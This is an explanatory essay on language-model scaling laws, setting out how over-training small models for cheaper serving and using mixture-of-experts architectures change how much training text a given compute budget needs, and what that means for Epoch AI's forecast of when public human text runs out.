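# How over-training and mixture-of-experts models raise the demand for training text

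## Training compute, tokens and the standard forecast

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, mostly from the web, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They have trained each generation of models on more text than the last. The supply of human-written text is limited, and researchers have tried to estimate when developers will have used all of it. The best-known forecast, from the research institute Epoch AI, has a median date of 2028.

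That date depends on how much text a model of a given size needs. Epoch AI used a ratio of about 20 tokens (pieces of words) for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. This ratio comes from 2022 experiments on the best use of a fixed training budget. Developers depart from the conditions of those experiments in two ways. They train small models on far more text than this ratio implies, because small models are cheap to run, and they build models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one piece of text. Both practices change how many tokens a given amount of computing requires, and therefore when the supply runs short.

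### Tokens, parameters and compute

A token is a piece of text that the model handles as one symbol, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. An English token averages about 0.8 of a word, so a novel of 100,000 words is roughly 125,000 tokens. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.94 characters of English per token for the new tokenizer and 3.17 for the old one, so the same text takes about a fifth fewer tokens with the new one. Differences of that size are small compared with the other uncertainties in the forecast.

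A model has N parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is never wholly predictable.

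Researchers measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the way to the prediction, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out which way to nudge the parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and over a whole training run

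C = 6ND,

where C is the training compute and D the number of tokens processed. Model size and text enter as a product because, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains, the adjustment has to be computed afresh for every example. The formula is an approximation, but a good one. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens; multiplying out gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure Meta reports.

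All this assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters on each token. Language models are stacks of layers, and a typical layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. An MoE layer replaces that one feed-forward network with many, called experts, each with its own parameters. A small extra network, the router, computes a score for each expert from the token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

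Suppose a layer has 64 experts of 100 million parameters each and the router picks four for each token. The experts hold 6.4 billion parameters in total, but each token uses only 400 million. An MoE model therefore has two parameter counts, the total parameters that the developer must store and the active parameters that process a given token. Compute depends on the active count, so N in C = 6ND always means active parameters. In a dense model the two counts are equal. MoE models were already well known in 2022, when Google's Switch Transformer and GLaM had passed a trillion total parameters. Meta still chose a dense design for Llama 3 in 2024 to keep training stable.

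### Twenty tokens per parameter

A developer with a fixed compute budget C can choose any parameter count N and token count D whose product is C/6. Loss is high if the model is large but trained on little text, or small but trained on a great deal. The split between size and text that gives the lowest loss lies between these extremes and is called compute-optimal.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. This was the accepted advice for a couple of years, and developers followed it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

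Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 dense models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. In one, they trained each size of model for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed the compute at nine levels, varied the model size at each, and found the bottom of the resulting valley in the loss. The last was to fit a formula to all the final losses:

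L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too few training tokens. A, B and the exponents α and β are estimated from the data.

Cutting D by a small percentage and raising N by the same percentage leaves compute unchanged. At the best split, such a swap can't lower the loss, so the formula requires αA/N^α to equal βB/D^β. Combined with C = 6ND, this makes the best number of tokens grow as C^b, where b = α/(α + β), and the best model size grow as C^(1−b). If α and β are equal, b is one half, so tokens and model size grow at the same rate and the ratio between them is the same at every budget. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that the tokens-per-parameter ratio is a sensible yardstick only when α and β are equal.

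Hoffmann and colleagues estimated b at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 using three methods, compared with Kaplan's 0.27. They attributed part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of the training steps as a run nears its end. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule length for every run. The loss measured partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to stop at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. This helped bias the result towards big models.

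"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated that compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Its first method gives 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion for one with 67 billion, and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same compute as its existing model Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent, and took less compute to run.

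Twenty tokens per parameter has been the field's rule of thumb ever since. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the standard, but warns that it is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. The rule does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

### How tokens grow with compute

Write r for the token ratio D/N. Then N = D/r, and putting that into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/r, or

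D = √(rC/6).

The number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute and with the square root of r, the ratio of tokens to parameters. If a developer raises r by a factor of k while keeping compute fixed, the model shrinks by a factor of √k, so training takes only √k times as many tokens. For example, training at five times the ratio takes about 2.2 times the text.

If the stock of text is S tokens and a model is trained on r tokens per parameter, a training run uses the whole stock when its compute reaches 6S²/r FLOP. Multiplying r by k divides that compute threshold by k, which is a larger effect than the √k increase in the tokens needed at a fixed compute budget.

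| Token ratio r | Active parameters at 10²⁶ FLOP | Tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute at which a run needs 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 100 | 408 billion | 41 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 400 | 204 billion | 82 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Going from 20 to 400 multiplies the tokens by about 4.5 and divides the compute in the last column by 20.

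The largest models have already passed 10²⁶ calculations in training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A dense model trained with that much compute would need about 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, about 129 trillion at 100 and about 258 trillion at 400. These are not estimates of what OpenAI used, and some of the compute may have gone to later stages of training that use little human text. At this scale, the choice of ratio determines whether a model needs about a fifth of a 300-trillion-token stock or most of it.

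### The forecast

In *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), Epoch AI estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. "Effective" means that the estimate includes two large adjustments to the raw count.

Villalobos and colleagues start the raw count from the number of pages in Google's index, which they estimate at about 250 billion, with a range from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, suggest an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Combining these figures and their uncertainties gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a check, they also estimated how much text the world's internet users produce each year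 and added up the years. That gave 3,100 trillion tokens, which they treat as an upper bound because it includes pages that search engines cannot reach.

Much of this text is useless for training. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the best results came from keeping only a tenth of the original crawl, though other filters have kept more. They estimate that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of the web, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model much. Developers can also train on the remaining text more than once. Based on experiments with repeated text, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this can enlarge the stock by up to five times.

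The adjustments roughly reduce 510 trillion tokens to a fifth, or about 100 trillion, and then count three passes over those, which makes 300 trillion. So the effective stock probably contains only about 100 trillion distinct tokens, and the rest is second and third passes over them. Repeating text to stretch the supply is therefore something the forecast already counts to a large extent.

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training text in two ways. The simpler one extrapolates past growth. Among about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in use at the time of writing held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little under four years. The other projection starts from a forecast of the compute available for the largest training run and converts it into tokens with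 the dense rule, D = √(20C/6). They used the same conversion for models whose developers keep their datasets secret, which gives about 13 trillion tokens each for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two projections are close until about 2030, after which limits on chips, power and money slow growth in the second. The final forecast gives them equal weight.

The median forecast is that demand for training text will match the supply in 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. The training run that reaches this point uses about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is more than the 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP needed to train on the headline stock of 300 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. The larger figure corresponds to a stock of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues allow for growth in the web's text of 0 to 10 percent a year, and 7 or 8 percent would be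 enough to account for the difference.

The size of the stock has a fairly small effect on the date it runs out. The top of the 90 percent interval for the stock is ten times the bottom, but demand that grows 2.4-fold a year increases tenfold in about two years and eight months. For the same reason, adding private messages and closed social media, which would bring the raw total to some 3,000 trillion tokens, would delay the date by only about a year and a half. The uncertainty is far wider in compute, because the compute needed to use up the stock grows with the square of its size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of 100 trillion tokens runs out at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and a stock of 1,000 trillion at 3 × 10²⁹.

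Datasets may also be growing faster than 2.4-fold a year. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), a news item on Stanford's 2025 AI Index, gives a doubling time of eight months for language-model datasets, or 2.8-fold a year. It gives a doubling time of five months for training compute, or 5.3-fold a year. If the ratio of tokens to parameters had been constant, datasets would have grown with the square root of compute, by only 2.3-fold a year. Together, the two rates imply that the ratio rises by about half every year. The source is second-hand and the two rates may describe different sets of models, so this is only weak evidence that the ratio is not fixed at 20.

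Epoch AI's supply estimate has changed a lot since 2022, when the team counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to have used it by 2024. Carefully filtered web text then turned out to train models better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Repeating text during training also proved mostly harmless in moderation, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Epoch AI does not seem to have revised the estimate since June 2024.

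AI now writes more of the web than it did then. Pew Research Center looked for AI-written text in pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It describes its findings as broadly in line with related work, including a 2026 study by Dolezal and colleagues that put the AI share of new web material at 35 percent. Pew could date only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in its samples, and those pages were not a random selection. Even so, a growing web is no longer good evidence of a growing stock of human writing, and the lower end of the 0 to 10 percent range looks more likely than it did.

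Reaching the limit would not halt progress, as Villalobos and colleagues recognize. A developer with no more text can still enlarge the model. They estimate that this can yield gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute with model and data scaled together, before the gains level off. They also expect developers to find substitutes, such as text written by models. They note that the limit would arrive sooner if developers trained on more text per parameter than is compute-optimal.

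### How firm the figure of 20 is

The forecast takes a ratio of tokens to parameters measured in small experiments and applies it to a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The fixed-compute experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues went up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude lower. The best token count grows with compute C as C^b and the best model size as C^(1−b), so their ratio changes as C^(2b−1) and is constant only if b is exactly 0.50. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in b. A ratio of 20 rises to 28 if b is 0.51 and to about 76 if b is 0.54.

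The original paper's figure of 0.54 for b came from the method that fitted a formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected it by recovering 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and fitting the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which conflicted with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself, because the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected fit gives a b of 0.49 and a ratio of around 20, so all three methods now agree. Its margin of error is also more realistic, about fifty times wider than the original. Extrapolated to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the corrected constants give about 14 tokens per parameter, and an error of one standard deviation in b would multiply or divide that by about 1.5.

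Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by as much as 15 percent from those implied by the model designs it describes. The optimal ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used. They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Shifting every count by a fixed amount, as happens when one team counts the parameters of the vocabulary table and another leaves them out, made the ratio rise or fall as compute grew.

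The Chinchilla result holds for Chinchilla's data and designs, and developers using other data have measured different exponents. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* collects several and extends each trend to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. The Chinese company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.47 in experiments up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Meta found 0.53 for Llama 3 in experiments up to 10²² FLOP. A chart from the start-up Imbue suggests about 0.59. All of these are compatible with about 20 tokens per parameter at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, but they diverge at higher compute, as the table shows. The table's last column continues each trend until a run needs 400 trillion tokens, the stock at the forecast's crossing point.

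| Source of the exponent | Data exponent b | Tokens per parameter near 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute at which a run needs 400 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 12 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Dense rule | 0.50 | 20 | 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Llama 3 | 0.53 | 41 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Imbue | 0.59 | 154 | 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 45 in compute, even without over-training or mixture-of-experts models.

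These rows are not equally reliable. Imbue's figure is read from a plot that spans only a hundredfold range of compute. DeepSeek's experiments were the smallest of the three. Meta's reached the highest compute, and Meta relied on the result for a very expensive training run. Its extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and it built almost exactly that. But even Meta's estimate is sensitive to small changes in the exponent. The published formula, D = 0.29 × C^0.53, gives about 10 trillion tokens at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17 per parameter, while Meta's own extrapolation gives 41. The gap seems to come from rounding, since an exponent of 0.538 would give back the 16.55 trillion. That difference in the third decimal place moves the result from just under the dense rule to twice the dense rule.

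Some of the spread between companies may be real. Besiroglu and colleagues mention DeepSeek's finding that better data lowers the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, in which case the optimal number of tokens would depend on the dataset as much as on the model. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reaches a related view from theory. It takes both exponents in the loss formula to be one third, which means the optimal ratio stays constant as compute grows. The ratio's value then depends on two coefficients, one for the difficulty of learning from limited text and one for the difficulty of learning with limited parameters. It is proportional to the cube of the first divided by the second, so a change in architecture or data that raised that quotient by 26 percent would double the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

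A more basic doubt is whether the Chinchilla formula is right to simply add the penalties for limited parameters and limited text, which makes the benefit of more text the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 training runs from an existing collection called Farseer and 134 of their own. They found that increasing text and parameters together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Their new formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, so that the benefit of more text depends on the model's size. This cut the error in predicting held-out runs by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests.

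The two formulas fit the middle of the data about equally well but can give very different optimal ratios of tokens to parameters. With constants fitted to the Farseer runs, the old formula gives several hundred tokens per parameter at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the new one gives a few dozen. Direct measurements of how the loss changes on those runs support the new formula, with a ratio that falls as compute rises. On Meta's own runs, however, the new formula gives a ratio that rises with compute. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction of the trend depends on the data and the architecture. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the link between the two penalties was weak and the old formula did about as well as the new one, which may be why the problem drew little attention in 2022.

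For a dense model near the frontier, 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable central guess, though it is at the low end of what large developers have acted on, and 40 is at least as well supported at the scale where Meta tried it. No published measurements settle the matter beyond 10²⁶ FLOP. The choice matters less in practice than the table might suggest, because the loss curve gets flatter around its minimum as compute increases, which Meta's researchers noticed while choosing the size of Llama 3. A developer can miss the optimum by a fair margin in either direction and still get nearly as good a model, so it can use less text when text is scarce, or more when it wants to save something else.

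## Why developers train small models on more text than is compute-optimal

The dense rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a developer also pays each time someone uses the model. Until early 2023, this running cost hardly affected model design. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes how developers had been choosing model sizes to minimize training compute, and how demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 far exceeded what they had planned for. Running the models then became a large part of developers' costs. One way to reduce that cost is to train a smaller model on more text to maintain its quality.

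### Cost over a model's lifetime

A finished model only has to make predictions, so it spends about 2 FLOP per active parameter on each token it reads or writes, not 6. If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens and then handles M tokens for its users, its lifetime compute is

6ND + 2NM.

The parameter count N appears in both terms, but the amount of training text D appears only in the first. Extra training text therefore adds compute only during training, while extra parameters also add compute for every token served.

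Serving a model takes as much total compute as training it when M, the number of tokens served, is three times D, the number of training tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so serving would use more compute than training after 4.2 trillion tokens served. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day, or about 125 billion tokens. A single model generating that much text would pass 4.2 trillion tokens in about five weeks.

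Use of models has grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that capacity for running agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI (2026) estimated that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

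### The cheapest model of a given quality

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) instead fixed the loss and the number of tokens the model would serve, M. They then looked for the N and D that minimize 6ND + 2NM while still giving that loss under the Chinchilla formula. They solved the equations numerically because there is no general closed-form solution. They used loss as a proxy for quality and assumed that two models with the same loss would attract the same use.

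In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter compute-optimal model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on 577 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, and serving it takes another 5.2 × 10²². A 7-billion-parameter model reaches the same loss with about 1.24 trillion training tokens. Training it takes more compute, 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, but serving it takes only 2.8 × 10²². The smaller model cuts total compute by 17 percent, from 9.7 to 8.0 × 10²² FLOP, but needs a little over twice as much training text.

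The saving depends heavily on how many tokens the model serves. To match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and serve only 100 billion tokens, the best design is barely different, with 6 billion parameters and 1.18 times the training text. To match a 30-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, the best design has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training text, and it saves 28 percent.

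These cases start from a higher baseline than the dense rule. The 13-billion-parameter model above gets 44 tokens per parameter because Sardana and colleagues used the constants Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The multiples are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute token counts.

### The trade-off worked by hand

Setting both exponents in the loss formula to one third makes the trade-off easy to calculate. One third only approximates the measured values, so the calculation that follows is an illustration and not a fit to any family of models.

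When the exponents are equal, the penalties for limited parameters and limited text are the same size at the compute-optimal split. If each is 1, the reducible loss, the part above E, is 2. Halving the model multiplies the parameter penalty by the cube root of 2, raising it to 1.26. To keep the total at 2, the text penalty has to fall to 0.74, which takes 1/0.74³, or about 2.47, times the tokens. With half the parameters and 2.47 times the tokens, training takes about 1.23 times the compute.

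So the developer spends 23 percent more on training and half as much on each token served. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the general rule that, at equal quality, extra training is worthwhile once the savings in serving exceed the added training cost. A half-size model reaches that point after serving about 1.4 times as many tokens as the full-size model would have trained on. Most commercial models would serve that many quickly.

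Shrinking the model further quickly raises the compute needed to reach the same loss. A quarter-size model needs 14 times the tokens and 3.6 times the compute. At one eighth of the optimal size, the parameter penalty alone is 2, so the text penalty would have to be zero, which would take infinite text. Models smaller than that can't reach the same loss with any amount of text.

The over-training factor is a model's token ratio divided by the compute-optimal ratio for its architecture. The half-size model has half the parameters and is trained on 2.5 times as many tokens, so its factor is about 5. The table lists higher factors calculated the same way.

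| Over-training factor | Model size at equal loss | Tokens at equal loss | Training compute at equal loss | At fixed compute, matches an optimal model with | Cheapest design when serving compute is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1× | 1× | 100% of the compute | zero |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5× | 1.2× | 81% | 0.7× training |
| 20 | 32% | 6.4× | 2.1× | 49% | 1.7× training |
| 100 | 22% | 22× | 5.0× | 20% | 3.6× training |
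| 1,000 | 17% | 166× | 28× | 4% | 9× training |

The fifth column is for a developer who can't raise the training budget and has to accept a worse model. At an over-training factor of 5, the model is √5 times smaller than the compute-optimal one and trains on √5 times as much text. The parameter penalty rises 31 percent and the text penalty falls 24 percent, so the reducible loss rises by just 3.6 percent. A compute-optimal model would reach that same loss with 81 percent of the compute. At a factor of 100, it would need only about a fifth of the compute to match the over-trained model.

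The last column comes from asking when a further cut in size stops paying. Cutting N by 1 percent saves 1 percent of training and serving compute together. Holding the loss steady then takes g percent more text, where g is the parameter penalty divided by the text penalty, and this adds g percent to the training compute alone. At the cheapest design the two amounts match, so g equals 1 + q, where q is serving compute divided by training compute. With exponents of one third, g is also the cube root of the over-training factor k. Hence

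k = (1 + q)³.

A developer who expects to spend as much compute on serving a model as on training it should over-train by a factor of 8. This factor is the cube of the ratio of total compute to training compute, so it rises quickly with demand. If serving takes twice as much compute as training, the factor is 27.

### How small a model can go

de Vries, in *Go smol or go home*, had made the same calculation in 2023 with the original Chinchilla constants, and got similar results for modest cuts. Half the optimal size cost 20 percent more compute and a quarter cost 188 percent more. He put the "critical model size" at around 30 percent of the optimal one, where the training compute doubles. This is a judgement about when returns become poor, and de Vries says as much. The point at which the formula itself gives out is lower, at about a tenth of the optimal size with his constants.

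That limit makes a common rule of thumb look optimistic. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes an earlier estimate that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute can save about one order of magnitude. A tenfold saving in inference compute from over-training alone is right at the limit of what the formula allows, and it would require more training compute than any developer would use.

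All of this relies on a formula fitted mostly to runs of up to about 100 tokens per parameter. To test higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Only the smallest size was trained at 10,000. The others stopped at 1,000 or lower, and the 6-billion-parameter model had a single run, at 20. In every case loss kept falling as the ratio rose, and average scores on a broad set of tests improved. For ratios from 20 to 500, loss also fell at nearly the same rate with each increase in compute.

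A small model's loss would keep falling steadily whether or not a critical size exists, so Sardana and colleagues seem too quick to take the lack of a plateau as a reason to doubt that one does. In the formula, the loss falls forever towards a floor set by the model's size, and the small model can never match a larger one whose loss is below that floor. Using the one-third exponents and the dense rule, a 150-million-parameter model trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter would match a compute-optimal model of about 840 million parameters, but it could never match one above 1.2 billion, however much text it was trained on.

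Their refitting of the formula is more informative, because it showed that constants estimated only from runs at ordinary ratios overstated how much the models would gain from very long training. No single set of constants described the 150-million-parameter model's longest runs well, which fits the doubt Videau and colleagues later raised about simply adding the two penalties. The lower rows of the table therefore probably understate how much text a small model needs to match a larger one, and a developer who had measured this would not shrink the model as far.

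### From operations to money

An operation during serving usually costs more than one during training. A model can process a whole batch of training text, or a user's whole prompt, in parallel. But it writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend most of that time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50 percent of their peak speed when training and reading prompts, and 1 percent when writing answers. They also assumed cheaper chips and lower-precision arithmetic for serving. Under these assumptions, each operation spent writing an answer costs about 18 times as much as one spent on training.

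That changes the best design a great deal. The table shows three of their cases, with the same loss across each row.

| Tokens served | Optimal for training alone | Least lifetime compute | Least lifetime cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 trillion | 7 billion parameters, 0.28 trillion tokens | 5.4 billion, 0.37 trillion | 2.9 billion, 0.93 trillion |
| 5 trillion | 30 billion, 1.56 trillion | 16.4 billion, 3.27 trillion | 8.6 billion, 12.1 trillion |
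| 10 trillion | 70 billion, 4.26 trillion | 41.6 billion, 7.92 trillion | 21.5 billion, 27 trillion |

In the bottom row, minimizing compute less than doubles the training text, while minimizing cost multiplies it by more than six and lowers the cost by 54 percent. The 21.5-billion-parameter model is trained on over 1,200 tokens per parameter. It is about 30 percent of the training-optimal size, close to the point where de Vries expected returns to become poor.

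These results depend heavily on the 1 percent figure, which comes from the low end of published measurements. A busy service can do better by generating answers for many users at once, so that each read of the parameters from memory serves all of them. Large developers probably have costs between those in the last two columns, which still leaves a range of two to six times the text.

Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to serving cost. In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) found that response times for models of the same size can differ by a factor of up to 3.5, depending on the models' shape. A developer can therefore get some of the speed of a smaller model by rearranging the layers, without training on extra text.

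The developer also has to guess the model's lifetime use before training it. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* calls the method of Sardana and colleagues impractical for this reason. The objection is partly fair, since companies badly misjudged demand in 2023, but a rough guess is still better than assuming no use, as the dense rule does. Moderate over-training also wastes relatively little compute if the guess is wrong. A developer who over-trains by a factor of 5 and then finds no customers has wasted about a fifth of the training compute.

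### A model of what developers would choose

Sardana and colleagues take demand as given. In practice a cheaper model attracts more use, and so does a better one. An appendix to the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues sketches a developer who takes both effects into account. With M for the tokens served, as above, the developer chooses the model size, the training text and the price P of a token to maximize

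M(P − 2N) − 6ND,

which is the margin on each token times the number of tokens, minus the cost of training. Prices are in units of compute. The budget for training and serving together is fixed, so 6ND + 2NM = C₀. Demand follows

M = M₀ × (reducible loss)^(−r) × P^(−h).

The number r measures how strongly customers respond to quality. A 1 percent fall in reducible loss raises demand by about r percent. Villalobos and colleagues argue that r should be at least 7. Reducible loss falls by only about 29 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. If r were much smaller, a bigger training run would not bring in enough extra business to pay for itself.

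The number h measures how strongly use responds to price. At h = 1, customers spend the same total whatever the price. Above 1, a price cut increases use enough to raise revenue. Villalobos and colleagues consider only values above 1.

They solved the model for three pairs of values of r and h. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the developer stays very close to the compute-optimal ratio. With r = 7 and h = 2, it over-trains by a factor of about 5. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, the factor rises with the size of the training run and is around 100 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

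The high values arise when customers respond strongly to price. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so the developer can lower the price. Use then grows by more than the price fell, and serving takes up more of the budget, which makes a still smaller model worthwhile. A profit-seeking developer also wants to minimize the cost of whatever it sells, so the rule k = (1 + q)³ gives a rough idea of the amounts. A factor of 5 corresponds to serving compute of 0.7 times training compute, and a factor of 100 to 3.6 times. Both are plausible for a popular model.

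Villalobos and colleagues consider an over-training factor of 5 reasonable for the largest models, though they acknowledge that the degree of over-training is hard to predict. They don't choose a higher factor because developers over-train most heavily where doing so takes little compute. The factor is near 100 for the smallest Llama 3 model and nearer 10 for the 70-billion-parameter one, and they expect it to be lower still for models at the limit of available compute. Their headline forecast assumes no over-training, because they care most about the best capabilities that a given amount of compute can achieve.

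The profit model gives little reason to prefer an over-training factor of 5 to one of 2 or 20. Nobody has measured r or h for language models, and modest changes in them move the answer from 1 to 100. The profit model also treats text as free to collect and leaves out competitors. It does show that ordinary commercial motives can produce any degree of over-training seen so far. A factor of 5 looks low for a heavily used language model and about right for one that a developer builds mainly to advance the frontier. It also protects the developer, at little extra cost, if demand turns out higher than expected.

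### Repeated sampling and long reasoning

The calculations so far assume that a model answers each question once. Developers now often improve results by using more compute on each question, either by generating several answers or by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning first. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that earlier work on lifetime compute minimized the training loss and did not treat inference as something to scale.

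Repeated sampling favours small models because they can make more attempts with the same inference compute. A model that solves a problem on 5 percent of attempts has a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Those ten attempts use about as much compute as one attempt by a model ten times larger, so the small model is more likely to solve the problem if the larger one succeeds 30 percent of the time.

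Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included inference compute in the choice of model size. They set one budget for training, 6ND, and another for inference, 2N times the number of samples, and looked for the best combination of parameters (N), training tokens (D) and samples. They used data from 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. An earlier scaling study supplied 85 of these models, and they trained the other 21 themselves, on far more text per parameter than usual.

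They described the results with two formulas. One is the Chinchilla formula with a third penalty that shrinks as the number of samples grows. The other predicts the chance of at least one right answer, allowing for some questions being much harder than others. Both put the best ratio far above 20 tokens per parameter. When fitted only to the 85 older models, the formulas predicted the new models' results fairly well, with average errors of 2.8 and 8.4 percent, though both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

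With 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, a 37-million-parameter model gets about 27 tries and a 901-million-parameter model gets one. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 37-million-parameter model succeeded on 49.9 percent of items. The best model from the usual range of token-to-parameter ratios, with 455 million parameters and about two tries, succeeded on 27.3 percent. The training budget implies about 115 billion tokens for the 37-million-parameter model, or about 3,100 per parameter, against about 21 per parameter for the 455-million-parameter model. Over-trained models won on all eight tests, but on the hardest they scored 0.14 percent against 0.07 percent, too low to show much about useful ability.

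The advantage remained after fine-tuning (a further round of training on the test tasks), although the best ratio fell somewhat. Roberts and colleagues link this drop to earlier evidence that over-trained models are harder to fine-tune.

Two things limit how far the result applies to large models. The experiments used less than a millionth of the compute of the largest training runs. They also counted a question as solved if any of the answers was right, which helps a user only if something can pick out the right one. Tests can do that for code, and proof checkers can do it for mathematics. For a legal opinion or a summary, the user would usually have to read through a weak model's 27 attempts to find a good one.

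Long reasoning also increases the compute used by attention, which the 2N in the lifetime formula leaves out. To generate each new token, a model uses stored data about every earlier token (the key-value cache), so the attention compute for a whole answer grows with the square of its length. Leaving it out makes little difference for short answers.

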